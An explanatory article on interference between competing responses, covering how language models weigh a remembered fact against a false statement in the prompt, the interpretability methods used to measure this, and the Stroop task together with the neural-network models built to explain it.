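# Interference between competing internal responses in neural networks and in language models' forced outputs

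## What a competing response is and how it is measured

Competing responses are two incompatible answers that both receive support inside a neural network on the same input. In most measured cases, training favours one answer and the current task requires the other. Researchers usually compare this conflict to the Stroop task from psychology, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour.

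Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) created a simple conflict of this kind in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* by giving language models the false sentence "The capital of Poland is London" and then asking for the capital of Poland. A language model predicts the next token of a text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Its training text repeatedly pairs Poland with Warsaw, so it has a preference for Warsaw, called its learned prior, before it processes anything else in the prompt. The prompt supplies a second candidate, London. If the task is to answer from the text provided, London is the required answer and Warsaw is the competing response.

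Yu and colleagues point out that their prompt is ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether the model should adopt the false sentence or correct it. The experimenter decides which answer counts as required, and the experiment is cleaner when the prompt includes that decision, for instance with the words "using only the passage above".

Interference here means the loss of support for the required answer relative to a matched control, an input that is as similar as possible but lacks the competing association. Machine-learning researchers also use the word in two senses that don't apply here. One is when several features share directions in a network's activation space, so that a reading of one picks up traces of the others. The other is forgetting, when later training damages something the network learned earlier.

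### How a transformer reaches a next token

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative.

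The layers contain attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to the current one, and feedforward blocks, which work on one position at a time. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream, so two answers can coexist in the same vector. For example, one head may copy London forward from the false sentence while another component adds information about Poland learned in training.

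At the last position the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of raw scores, the logits. The softmax function then turns the logits ℓ into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(ℓ(i)) / Σ exp(ℓ(j)), with the sum running over all tokens j.

Suppose the required answer, London, has a logit of 5, its competitor, Warsaw, has 4, and every other token's logit is low enough to ignore. The margin, which is London's logit minus Warsaw's, is 1. Since e is about 2.72, London's probability is 2.72/3.72, or about 73%, and Warsaw's is 27%. If a single attention head then adds 2 to Warsaw's logit, the margin becomes −1 and the two probabilities swap. London's probability falls by 46 points even though its logit is unchanged, because probabilities must add up to one.

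If London starts with a margin of 7, the same push of 2 towards Warsaw only lowers London's probability from 99.9% to 99.3%. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They trust the difference between two logits more than any other single measure, because components add to logits and the effect on probability depends on everything else in the sum. The difference also cancels whatever raises both answers' logits equally, such as a head that boosts all city names. For single tokens, subtracting log-probabilities gives the same result as subtracting logits, because the softmax denominator cancels. For longer answers, researchers can add up the log-probabilities of the tokens.

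### Probability in the output

Saying that two responses compete in a model can mean three different things. The weakest claim is that the model assigns probability to both responses in its output. A stronger claim is that the network represents both internally. The strongest is that each response has some component that causally promotes it, so that weakening the component shifts the output towards the other response. Studies often establish one of these claims but describe it in terms that fit another, so it helps to distinguish the tools used to test each.

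Output probabilities are the easiest measure to obtain and the easiest to overinterpret. A model that gives Warsaw 50% and London 50% may contain two strong, opposed associations, or it may have almost no relevant information. For example, a model asked whether a fair coin landed heads or tails should split its probability evenly, and this requires no conflict in the network. In the Poland case, the model may also be dividing its probability between two readings of the question. The distribution alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

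A matched control does better. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, uses prompts that give a familiar word a temporary meaning. One prompt cites a glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks, using only the glossary, for a word related to "doctor". The required answer is forest and the competitor is hospital. The control replaces "doctor" in both places with a word of weak associations, such as "class", and leaves the two candidate answers alone. With S(x) standing for log P(forest) − log P(hospital) on prompt x, the interference is

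Δ = average S(neutral prompts) − S(conflict prompt).

In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, S is 8.03 on the conflict prompt and averages 16.64 over six neutral ones, so Δ is 8.61. Forest is about 3,000 times as probable as hospital on the conflict prompt, compared with about 17 million times at the neutral average. Because forest is more probable in both conditions, a test that checked only which of the two answers was more probable would show no difference between the conditions.

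The subtraction controls for general uncertainty about how to follow a glossary, which would lower the margin on both prompts and leave Δ near zero. However, it depends on how well the familiar and neutral words are matched. They may also differ in frequency or in how readily they accept a new meaning. Averaging over several neutral words makes Δ depend less on which ones were chosen, but it does not remove such differences. Δ also does not show where in the network the competition occurs. The same value could come from a network that represents both forest and hospital until the last layer, or from one that only encodes the new definition less well when the word is familiar.

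### Representation inside the network

The logit lens is the most direct way to look inside. It takes the residual stream h at an intermediate layer and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix W, as if that layer were the last:

logits at layer k = W · norm(h(k)).

Repeating this at every layer gives a trajectory for each candidate answer. In *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, Lee and Yoshinaga (2026) applied the method to open Llama and Qwen models instructed to judge statements with the single word True or False. They tracked the logits of both words and their near-synonyms. The two groups separated clearly when the model answered correctly but stayed close when it answered wrongly, and Lee and Yoshinaga take the narrow gap as a sign of the model's "internal hesitation". They also found that the logits of the affirmative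 words tended to rise first whether or not the statement was true.

The work appeared at a conference without peer review, and "hesitation" is an interpretation. We would also expect a narrow gap halfway through the network if the model had never learned the fact, so the gap is as ambiguous as the output. The early rise of "true" is more suggestive of competition, because it looks like a default that later layers have to override. Still, the lens shows only what an observer can decode from a layer. In their survey of interpretability methods, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that such decoding doesn't establish whether later layers use the information.

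The same mistake is even easier to make with a linear probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a network's activations. If a probe recovers Warsaw from the middle layers while the model writes London, that is not enough to conclude that the model has computed the true answer and is suppressing it.

One problem with a probe is that it may have learned the property by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) checks for this by training the same kind of probe on labels that only the probe itself could learn. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real property minus its score on these labels. Belinkov (2021) reports in *Probing Classifiers* that linear probes tend to do well on this test, but he also reviews studies in which classifiers recovered significant information from random features.

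The other obstacle is that even a sound probe may detect information the model does not use. When the prompt contains the word "Poland", much related information (the capital, the continent, the first letter) may be recoverable from the activations without affecting the answer. Belinkov cites work in which probes detected properties that made no difference to the network's original task. For this reason, *Before the Choice* (2026), a framework for studying how models represent upcoming outputs, distinguishes decodable information from information that behaviour depends on. Barez and colleagues likewise recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, but not to prove that a model uses a property. A failed probe is also only weak evidence that a property is absent.

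Removing the information comes closer to a test of use. In amnesic probing, the researcher takes the direction w that the probe relies on and subtracts from the activation h whatever lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w.

If subtracting the information changes the model's behaviour, the information probably mattered, provided the subtraction didn't damage anything else. If the behaviour stays the same, the result is inconclusive, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

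Researchers can use a probe only to look for a property they have thought of in advance. Sparse autoencoders relax this requirement. They are auxiliary networks that learn to reconstruct a model's activations from a small number of directions in a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, tend to be active for a recognisable concept. Finding a Warsaw feature and a London feature active at the same position would be good evidence that the network represents both cities, but it would not show whether either feature influences the answer. Barez and colleagues discuss a feature for "confessing previous faults" that appears in one version of a model. They point out that its presence does not establish that the model uses it, and that its apparent absence from another version does not mean that the model lacks a corresponding representation.

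### Components that push for an answer

Because the residual stream is a sum, the margin is very nearly a sum as well (a rescaling step before the unembedding is the complication). Each attention head contributes

(u(required) − u(competitor)) · o,

where the two u's are the unembedding rows for the two answers and o is the vector that the head adds to the stream. Yu and colleagues computed this for every head in their models. In the one they studied most closely, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, that gives 384 numbers, some favouring London and some Warsaw. This is head attribution, and it turns a vague idea of rival influences into a list of suspects.

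The calculation measures only what a head adds directly to the final scores, so it misses any effect the head has through other heads. It also doesn't predict how the rest of the network would respond if the head's output were removed. Yu and colleagues therefore ran a causal test, in which they multiplied the output of selected heads by a chosen factor and observed which city the model wrote.

Activation patching is the general form of such tests. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt ("The Eiffel Tower is in") and stores its activations, then runs it on a corrupted prompt ("The Colosseum is in"). The third run repeats the corrupted prompt but overwrites one component's activation with the stored one. If Paris comes back, that component matters for producing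 Paris. Wang adapts the procedure to conflict by copying activations from the neutral prompt into the conflict prompt and expressing the result as a fraction of the lost margin M:

R = (M(patched) − M(conflict)) / (M(neutral) − M(conflict)).

An R of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and an R of 1 that it restored the whole margin.

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. If either of two heads can do the job alone (an OR gate), disabling one changes nothing, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that it plays no part. If the job takes both heads (an AND gate), restoring only one changes nothing. Real models also contain backup heads that become active when the usual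 one fails. In one study they cite, the backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so the disabled head looked much less important than it was.

The choice of measure matters especially for competition, because the components of interest often work against the required answer. Zhang and Nanda looked for two such attention heads in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. After corruption, the correct name had a probability of only 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 points. They missed one of the two heads when they measured probability, but found both when they used the logit difference. A study that reports only probabilities may therefore miss components that support the competing response.

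The margin can also mislead, since it can rise either because the required answer gains or because the competitor loses. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that simply damages the model may look successful because it lowers the logit of a wrong answer that the corrupted prompt had made very probable. Wang's results show why both logits need reporting. In Gemma-2-2B, three matched patches lowered the competitor's logit by 3.72 and left the required answer's almost unchanged (+0.17), so the margin rose by 3.89. When Wang took one of the three activations from an unrelated item, the competitor's logit fell further, by 6.02, but the required answer's fell by 8.04, so the margin shrank. Ranking the patches by the competitor's logit alone would have put the failed patch above the successful one.

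Steering is a blunter intervention, in which the researcher adds a chosen vector, often a direction identified by a probe or a sparse autoencoder, to the model's activations and checks whether the output changes as predicted. A positive result shows that the direction can change the answer, but not that it does so at the strength it has on ordinary inputs. A large enough vector may also put the network into a state that no ordinary text would produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general account of deep learning theory, lists such unnatural states among the main risks of patching and calls for several kinds of evidence together: patching restores the behaviour, removal destroys it, a simpler circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. The strongest claim about Poland would need separate evidence of this kind for a component that promotes London and for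 one that promotes Warsaw.

### Kinds of forced output

Many of the relevant experiments make a model produce something other than its own best answer. An output is forced when something other than that answer constrains it. The constraint may be an instruction in the prompt, such as an order to answer from a passage or to reply with one word. It may come from earlier training in which researchers taught the model to give a wrong answer. It may be a prefill, which is text that someone places at the start of the model's reply as if the model had written it. The experimenter may also intervene on the activations by steering or patching. Finally, the vocabulary may have no token or sequence of tokens for something the model can represent.

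What a measurement can show depends on where the constraint is applied. If it comes from an instruction, the model has to process both the instruction and the question, and it may fail at either. A prefill supplies the words, so the useful measurements are the probability that the model would have produced them and what it writes next. If the experimenter has added a vector for one of the answers, finding that answer inside the network doesn't show how the model normally works. If the required answer is missing from the vocabulary, it has no logit, so there is no margin to compute.

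## The Stroop task and the small network built to explain it

The Stroop task measures competition between a practised response, reading a word, and a required one, naming the colour of its ink. In *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, Stroop (1935) printed the words red, blue, green, brown and purple in inks that never matched the word. He asked 100 students to name the ink colours aloud as fast as they could. They took 110.3 seconds on average to name 100 ink colours, compared with 63.3 seconds for 100 coloured squares, so the conflicting words added 47 seconds, or 74%.

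In the opposite task, the ink color hardly mattered. Another 70 students read 100 of the conflicting words aloud and took only 2.3 seconds longer than with the same words in black. Stroop didn't consider this difference reliable. MacLeod, in *The Stroop Effect*, describes both results as highly replicable.

Stroop attributed the asymmetry to training. People learn to respond to a printed word by reading it, but they learn many responses to a colour, such as admiring it, reaching for it or naming it. In a third experiment, 32 students practised naming the ink colours of conflicting words for eight days. Their average time for 50 words fell from 49.6 to 32.8 seconds. Their time on plain coloured figures improved by only 4 seconds, so faster colour naming in general accounted for less than a quarter of that gain. The practice also slowed their reading of conflicting words from 19.4 to 34.8 seconds,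 but a day of reading practice then brought the time down to 22.0 seconds.

Later psychologists often explained the effect by speed. People read faster than they name colours, so the word's name is ready first and interferes with naming the colour. If that were the whole explanation, a colour shown early enough should disrupt reading, but Glaser and Glaser found in 1982 that it did not, even with a head start of 400 milliseconds. Another common account held that reading is automatic, meaning it runs whether or not a person attends to it, while colour naming is controlled, meaning it needs attention. Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, replaced this division with a single quantity, the strength of a processing pathway, and built a small neural network to show that differences in strength were enough to explain the effect.

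### Two pathways and a task unit

The network handles two colours, red and green, and has twelve units. Two input units stand for the ink colours and two for the printed words. Each pair feeds its own pair of intermediate units, and all four intermediate units feed the same two response units, "red" and "green". The remaining two are task units, one for naming colours and one for reading words.

A unit's net input is the sum of the activations that reach it, each multiplied by the strength of the connection it comes through:

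net(j) = Σ a(i) · w(i,j).

The unit responds gradually, because it keeps a running average n of its net input and converts that average into an activation between 0 and 1:

n(t) = τ · net(t) + (1 − τ) · n(t−1)

a(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−n(t))).

With a small τ, activation takes many cycles to build up, which gives the network something comparable to a reaction time. The second formula is the logistic function, which is steepest where n is 0 and nearly flat where n is very negative or very positive. The task units depend on this shape. Every intermediate unit has a built-in bias of about −4, which holds its activation near 0.02, where it barely responds to input. When the colour task unit is on, it adds 4 to the net input of both intermediate units in the colour pathway. This raises their net input to 0 and their activation to 0.5, where they respond most strongly to further input. Both units receive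 the same boost, so the task unit gives neither red nor green an advantage.

Cohen and colleagues trained the network on words and colours separately, never together, with the appropriate task unit switched on. They used backpropagation, which repeatedly adjusts the connections to reduce the error in the output. Each word appeared in every pass through the training set, while each colour appeared with a probability of 0.1, so the network had about ten times as much training on words. By the end, the connection from an input unit to its intermediate unit had a strength of 2.63 in the word pathway and 2.20 in the colour pathway. The word pathway's connections to the response units were stronger too.

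These strengths determine how active an intermediate unit becomes when its colour or word appears. Cohen and colleagues work out the values for an unattended pathway, and the same formula gives the others:

| Pathway | Task unit on | Task unit off |
|---|---|---|
| Colour (2.20) | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Word (2.63) | 0.93 | 0.20 |

Suppose the network has to name the ink colour of the word GREEN printed in red. The colour unit reaches 0.90 and the word unit only 0.20. The word unit's connections to the response units are stronger, but not by enough to make up the difference, so the network answers "red" despite some support for "green". If both task units were on, the colour unit would still reach 0.90 but the word unit would reach 0.93, and the network should answer "green". The weaker colour pathway can therefore control the response only because the task unit leaves the stronger word pathway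 mostly unresponsive.

When the task is to read the word, the word unit reaches 0.93 and the colour unit 0.14. The colour's weak signal then passes through weaker connections, so it barely affects the response. Unequal training thus produces both the interference and its asymmetry, even though the two pathways work in the same way.

### From activations to reaction times

To obtain a reaction time, Cohen and colleagues gave each response an accumulator that starts at 0 and collects evidence on every cycle. The amount varies randomly around a mean of

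μ = 0.1 × (activation of this response − activation of its strongest rival),

and the network responds when one accumulator reaches 1. Suppose, ignoring the noise and the gradual build-up, that "red" has an activation of 0.9 and "green" 0.1. The "red" accumulator gains 0.08 per cycle and reaches the threshold after about 12.5 cycles. With activations of 0.7 and 0.3 it gains 0.04 and needs 25. In the simulation of the basic Stroop task, each cycle corresponded to 12 milliseconds, so the difference would be about 150 milliseconds. The response is the same either way. As with the margin between two logits, the conflict shows up in a graded measure before it changes the answer.

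Cohen and colleagues compared the network with experiments that timed responses to single words. People typically read a colour word in 350–450 milliseconds and name a colour in 550–650. A conflicting word lengthens colour naming by roughly 100 milliseconds, while a word that agrees with the ink shortens it by about 20 to 50. The network reproduced this pattern, including the smaller effect of agreeing words. Earlier theorists had often attributed that difference to a separate mechanism, but in the network it comes mainly from the logistic function. If a response unit has a net input of 1.5, its activation is 0.82. Adding 0.5 to the input raises the activation by 0.06, but subtracting 0.5 lowers it by 0.09, because the curve flattens towards 1.

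The network also explained why showing the colour before the word has little effect on reading the word. An unattended colour sends little activation to the response units, however early it appears. Early colours did slightly affect reading in the network, which Glaser and Glaser had not seen in people, but Cohen and colleagues cite other data in which a small effect appeared under some conditions.

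### Automaticity as a matter of degree

The most demanding test came from an experiment that MacLeod and Dunbar had published in 1988. They taught people colour names for four unfamiliar shapes, so a shape called "blue" might appear in green. Participants practised for 20 days, and MacLeod and Dunbar tested them after days 1, 5 and 20 on naming the shapes and on naming the colours they appeared in.

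After one day of practice, naming a shape took over 100 milliseconds longer than naming a colour. Conflicting colours slowed shape naming, but the shapes had no effect on colour naming. By the fifth day, each task interfered with the other. After 20 days and 2,520 trials per shape, shape naming was slightly faster than colour naming, the shapes strongly disrupted colour naming, and the colours had much less effect on shape naming. By the usual criteria, colour naming is controlled when it competes with reading, but it was automatic when it competed with newly learned shape names.

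Cohen and colleagues simulated this by adding an untrained pathway for shapes to the network, which had already learned to name colours, and giving it as many exposures per shape as people had received. The two tasks reversed roles in the simulation too. Colour naming was the stronger process at the start, although its pathway had not changed since the simulation in which it was the weaker one. A task's role therefore depends on the strength of its pathway relative to its competitor's, which makes automaticity a matter of degree.

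The model also implies that even a strong process needs some attention. When Cohen and colleagues reduced the activity of the task units, word reading slowed, though less than colour naming did. This agrees with earlier experiments in which the allocation of attention affected how much a word interfered with colour naming.

The simulation did not match the human data when the two tasks were about equally practised. People showed substantial interference in both directions, about as large as at the extremes of training, but the network showed only a little. Cohen and colleagues report that the weak interference was a robust property of the model. They considered whether the human result might be an average over people or shapes that showed interference in opposite directions, but rejected the idea because averaging should have made the effect smaller.

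The untrained shape pathway was also much slower than people were on their first days. To match the human times, Cohen and colleagues added an indirect pathway with ready-made connections to represent deliberate strategies, such as remembering that a shape looks like Florida and is therefore "orange". They acknowledge that this is only an approximation. The model therefore explains how practice strengthens a response, but not how people follow a new instruction before they have practised it.

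### Conflict as a signal for control

In the 1990 network, the experimenter sets how active a task unit should be. Cohen and colleagues left open how a person would set that level. In 2001 Botvinick, Cohen and other colleagues proposed that the brain measures how strongly incompatible responses are active together and uses the result to adjust attention. They called this conflict monitoring and suggested that the anterior cingulate cortex does the measuring.

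For two responses that inhibit each other equally, the measure is, up to a constant factor, the product of their activations:

conflict = a(red) × a(green).

If "red" has an activation of 0.9 and "green" 0.1, the conflict is their product, 0.09. If both are at 0.5, it is 0.25. For more than two responses, the conflict is the sum of these products over all incompatible pairs, each weighted by the strength of the inhibition between the two responses.

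The activations don't have to add up to 1, so the measure can distinguish strong support for both responses from weak support for both. Two responses at 0.9 give a conflict of 0.81, while two at 0.1 give 0.01. Output probabilities lose this distinction, as with the even split between Warsaw and London. Applying the formula to them would therefore measure uncertainty between the two answers rather than conflict in Botvinick and colleagues' sense.

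A feedback loop then links conflict to attention. High conflict on one trial increases the activity of the colour task unit on later trials, which makes the colour pathway more responsive and reduces the word's relative influence. Conflict then falls, and attention to the colour gradually weakens. Because frequent conflict keeps attention on the colour, the loop accounts for the well-known finding that the difference between incongruent and congruent trials shrinks when most trials in a block are incongruent.

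Schmidt and others have argued that the same finding may not require monitoring. If the word RED appears mostly in green ink, people can learn that it predicts the response "green" and respond quickly on those trials. Ordinary Stroop experiments contain a similar regularity. With four colours and half the trials congruent, RED appears in red ink on half its trials and in each other ink on a sixth. *The loci of Stroop effects* (Parris, Hasshim and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which removing this correlation substantially reduced the Stroop effect. It describes the appeal to cognitive control as controversial for this reason, and notes that research on control tends not to address where the conflict arises. The product formula has the same limitation, since it measures conflict between active responses but doesn't explain what activated them.

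### Objections to the 1990 model

*Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect* (MacLeod, 1991) reviewed some 400 studies and listed 18 reliable findings that a successful theory must explain. The 1990 network accounts for several of the most important, but Cohen and colleagues chose many of its settings to fit human data, including the learning rate, the response threshold, the strength of attention and the initial connections from the inputs. They also set the attentional effect separately for different experiments. They report that training ratios from 5:1 to 20:1 gave comparable results once they adjusted other settings, so the exact ratio of 10:1 isn't essential. But this flexibility makes the close match in milliseconds weak evidence for the mechanism. The direction of the asymmetry and its reversal with practice are better evidence, because they follow from unequal training without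 a separate rule for each task.

Another objection is that people may not learn by strengthening connections. In Logan's 1988 theory, people store each encounter with a stimulus as a separate memory, and the memory they retrieve first determines the response. The theory also explains why practice makes people faster. Cohen and colleagues reply that a race between memories has the same problem as the speed account, because it predicts that a colour shown long enough before the word will disrupt reading.

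The 1990 model fits the data on word timing less well. In Glaser and Glaser's experiment, a word shown more than 200 milliseconds before the colour caused very little interference. In the simulation, showing the word earlier increased interference because the word's activation had longer to build up. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people habituate to the word and that their model lacks this process. This is plausible, but they did not test it by adding habituation to the model.

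Researchers also dispute where the competition takes place. In the network, the two pathways meet only at the response units. An experiment by Dunbar in 1985 gives this some support. People named a picture of an animal while ignoring the name of another animal printed on it. They took 657 milliseconds in the control condition, 781 when the word was one of the answers used in the experiment, such as HORSE, and 748 when it was an animal that was never an answer, such as GOAT. Being a possible answer made a word more disruptive, and the network matched these times closely once Cohen and colleagues gave the unused responses a small negative bias. But even words that were never answers slowed people by 91 milliseconds, most of the 124-millisecond delay caused by words that were. The simulation accounts for this by giving the unused words response units too.

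Parris and colleagues point to evidence that is harder to explain by competition between responses. The word "table", or a pronounceable non-word such as "fanit", slows colour naming more than a row of Xs does, though neither names a competing colour. They attribute the delay to task conflict, meaning that seeing something readable activates the whole task of reading, which competes with the task of naming colours. They consider the evidence for task conflict strong, but think existing methods can't cleanly separate competition between sounds, between meanings and between responses. In the 1990 version of the network, only the instruction activates the task units. A version in which stimuli could also activate them might produce task conflict.

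Task conflict also complicates the choice of control. Stroop's control was coloured squares, which have nothing to read, so some of the 47 seconds he measured may come from the presence of a readable word rather than from competing colour names. Using congruent words as the control would keep a readable word in both conditions, but the measured difference would then also include the time saved when the word matches the ink colour.

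Small changes to the display can have large effects. Parris and colleagues describe experiments in which colouring a single letter instead of the whole word reduced or removed the Stroop effect, and others in which making the words smaller reversed it. These results don't refute pathway strength as an explanation, because a network could represent a small word by a weaker input. But they show that how strongly the word influences a given trial depends on more than past practice. LibreTexts' *Top down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing*, a textbook chapter, reports that researchers have applied the 1990 model to a wide range of phenomena by changing the labels on its units. This suggests that the principle is general, but also that a good fit is weak evidence of which processes the units correspond to in any particular case.

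### The Stroop effect as a cost of responding quickly

Prabhakaran, Grasemann and colleagues (2025), in *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times*, object that earlier models reproduce interference by adjusting the strengths of pathways and don't show why efficient processing should produce it. This is a little unfair to the 1990 network, whose pathway strengths come from training. But that network doesn't explain why a system that could suppress the word more strongly would let it affect the response at all.

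The model uses two self-organizing maps, sheets of units in which neighbouring units learn to respond to similar inputs. One map represents 16 colours by their red, green and blue values, and the other represents their Spanish names by sound. Connections between the maps strengthen when a colour and its name are active together. Within each map, nearby units excite one another and all units inhibit one another, so an initially diffuse pattern of activity gradually settles on one answer.

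To simulate a Stroop trial, Prabhakaran and colleagues present a colour to the colour map and a word to the word map. Activation flows from the colour map into the word map, where it competes with the word already there. The model responds when the uncertainty in the word map, measured as entropy, falls below one bit. The response time is the number of steps this takes.

The optimisation concerns how strongly the printed word enters the word map. Prabhakaran and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. A strong word made responses faster when it matched the colour but caused more errors when it didn't. For each setting they computed

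q = normalised incongruent errors + normalised incongruent time + normalised congruent time,

where each term runs from 0 for the best observed value to 1 for the worst. They chose a strength of 0.45 as the best balance. At that setting the model named every colour correctly with a matching word, 87.5% with no word and 83.0% with a conflicting one. Correct responses took about 55 steps longer with a conflicting word than with a matching one, and about 36 steps longer with no word. On this account, interference is the price of using words that are often helpful.

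Compared with no word, a matching word saved the network about 36 steps and a conflicting word added only about 19, whereas in people a conflicting word usually slows responses more than a matching word speeds them up. The control condition may partly explain this difference, since with no word the word map has to start from nothing, which is not much like looking at a coloured square or a row of Xs. Only 16 trials had no word, against 240 with a conflicting one, so the difference in accuracy between those conditions is uncertain.

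The optimal amount of influence from the word also depends on the formula for q, which weights speed on congruent and incongruent trials equally. Colour words rarely appear in conflicting ink in ordinary life, and a measure that reflected this would favour more influence from the word, while one that counted only errors on incongruent trials would favour less. Prabhakaran and colleagues simulated colour naming but not reading, so their results don't address the asymmetry that Stroop found. Their account is compatible with the 1990 one, since practice could determine how strongly the word influences the response, and the benefits of matching words could explain why people don't suppress that influence completely.

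## A remembered fact against a false statement in the prompt

The 1990 Stroop network was built with two pathways that join at the response units. A language model also has two ways to answer a question about a fact, but it learns them during training. After the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is", a transformer can recall Warsaw from its weights or copy London from the first sentence. Both processes write to the residual stream at the last position.

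Recall begins at the word "Poland". Feedforward blocks in the early and middle layers add information about the country to the vector at that position. Attention heads in later layers then move the relevant part, here the capital, to the last position.

Copying usually takes two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head adds information about the previous token to each position's vector, so the vector at "London" records that it followed "is". When the model reaches the final "is", the later head uses that record to attend to "London" and raises London's logit. This mechanism works for any word and requires no knowledge of geography.

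A single head can also do both jobs. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, construct a transformer with two layers and one head per layer that solves a recall task and a copying task perfectly. The second head attends to the copied word with strength C1 and to the subject of the fact with strength C2. It then amplifies what it finds there by C3 and C4 respectively. Attention strengths pass through a softmax, so the two logits are, up to a common factor,

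logit(London) = exp(C1) · C3

logit(Warsaw) = exp(C2) · C4.

If C1 is 2 and the other three are 1, London scores 7.4 and Warsaw 2.7. Raising C4 to 3 brings Warsaw to 8.2, which changes the answer to Warsaw. Li and colleagues also show that, under simplifying assumptions, ordinary training produces such a head. The strengths depend partly on how many examples of each task the training data contains, so a frequently repeated fact should be harder to override.

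### Frequency, size and wording

Yu and colleagues tested this prediction in 2023 on world capitals. They combined 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts, and ran them on models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often each name occurs in it. The more often a country appeared, the more often the models gave its real capital. However common the country was, the models were less likely to repeat the false capital from the prompt if it was a common name such as Beijing than if it was a rare one such as Palikir. Larger models gave the real capital more often, first for common countries and then, as size increased further, for rarer ones.

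Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models still tended to favour the remembered capital, with a rank correlation of 0.48. The effect of the country's frequency met their criterion in only 17 models, and in Qwen3-32B, the largest, the correlation was about zero. They suggest that a model trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with Pythia's 300 billion, may have learned even rare capitals so well that frequency no longer matters. Alternatively, their frequency estimates may be poor, because they had to use general word counts for models whose training data is private.

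The wording of the question had a much larger effect. Qwen3-14B never favoured the remembered capital when the prompt used Yu and colleagues' question format, but favoured it 95% of the time when the question became "Of course, the capital of Poland is". When the prompt stated the falsehood twice, every Pythia model chose the false city in at least 85% of cases. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed the statement to "The capital of Poland is not London", the smallest Pythia model they tested chose London about as often as before, as we would expect if it copied the city without taking account of "not". In the 12-billion-parameter version, the negation reduced London's share by 42 percentage points.

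Inserting 128 tokens of irrelevant text about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B but lowered it by 39 percentage points in one of the Ministral models. A model therefore has no fixed preference for memory or context that a single template could measure. Some of these prompt changes may alter the answer without affecting the strength of recall or copying. "Of course" may simply suggest that the writer wants the true capital, which resolves the original prompt's ambiguity.

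A model may also give the false answer because it cannot recall the true one. Fouilhé and colleagues checked this by asking models for the same facts without the false statement. GPT-2 and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors in the dataset, so their failure to name the real author after a false statement is not evidence of competition. For capitals and official languages, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more.

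This check does not show how much of the loss the false answer itself causes. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a study by Cheng and colleagues in which placing a passage before a question displaced six language models' trained answers in over 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. A better control for interference would therefore contain an irrelevant sentence of the same length instead of no sentence. The paper says the displacement happens because copying heads stop tracking the passage and feedforward blocks overwrite it with trained knowledge. Both faults would favour the trained answer, so it is hard to see how they could explain its loss.

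### Heads that favour one answer

Yu and colleagues applied head attribution to Pythia-1.4B to find which components promote each answer. They used 100 prompts on which the model had given the false city and 100 on which it had given the real one. Most heads' effects varied from prompt to prompt, but some heads consistently promoted one answer. From these, they picked the heads whose rescaling changed the most answers, a "memory head" (head 7 in layer 15) and an "in-context head" in layer 19.

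Their most successful intervention multiplied the memory head's contribution by −0.7. On the full set of prompts, false answers rose from 26% to 86.2% (the abstract gives 88%) and remembered answers fell from 43% to 4%. The rise of 60 points is larger than the fall of 39, so about a third of the new false answers must have replaced replies that named neither city. Because the factor was negative, the intervention reversed the head's contribution instead of just switching it off, so the head now suppressed Warsaw where it had promoted it before.

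Moving the model towards the truth was harder. Strengthening the memory head raised remembered answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues translated the head's main output directions into words, many of which were geographical. On CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many domains, the same intervention reduced both remembered and false answers and produced more invalid ones. The head seems to supply information about places rather than act as a general switch between memory and context.

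Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used CounterFact. Their prompts have the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", so the remembered answer is Apple and the answer to copy from the prompt is Google. They selected 10,000 prompts and studied GPT-2 small (12 layers of 12 heads) and Pythia-6.9B. GPT-2 small favoured the false answer in 96% of cases, and Pythia did so in 70%.

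They used the logit lens to follow both answers through every layer of GPT-2 small and at every position in the prompt. In the early layers, the logit for the true answer, Apple, was highest at the subject, "iPhone", and the logit for the false answer, Google, was highest at the word "Google". The first feedforward block raised the true answer's average logit at the second mention of the subject from 0.9 to 1.93. At the last position, both logits grew from below 1 in the early layers to about 15 at the end. They stayed close until the fifth layer, after which the false answer gradually moved ahead. There was no sign that one answer's logit had to fall for the other's to rise.

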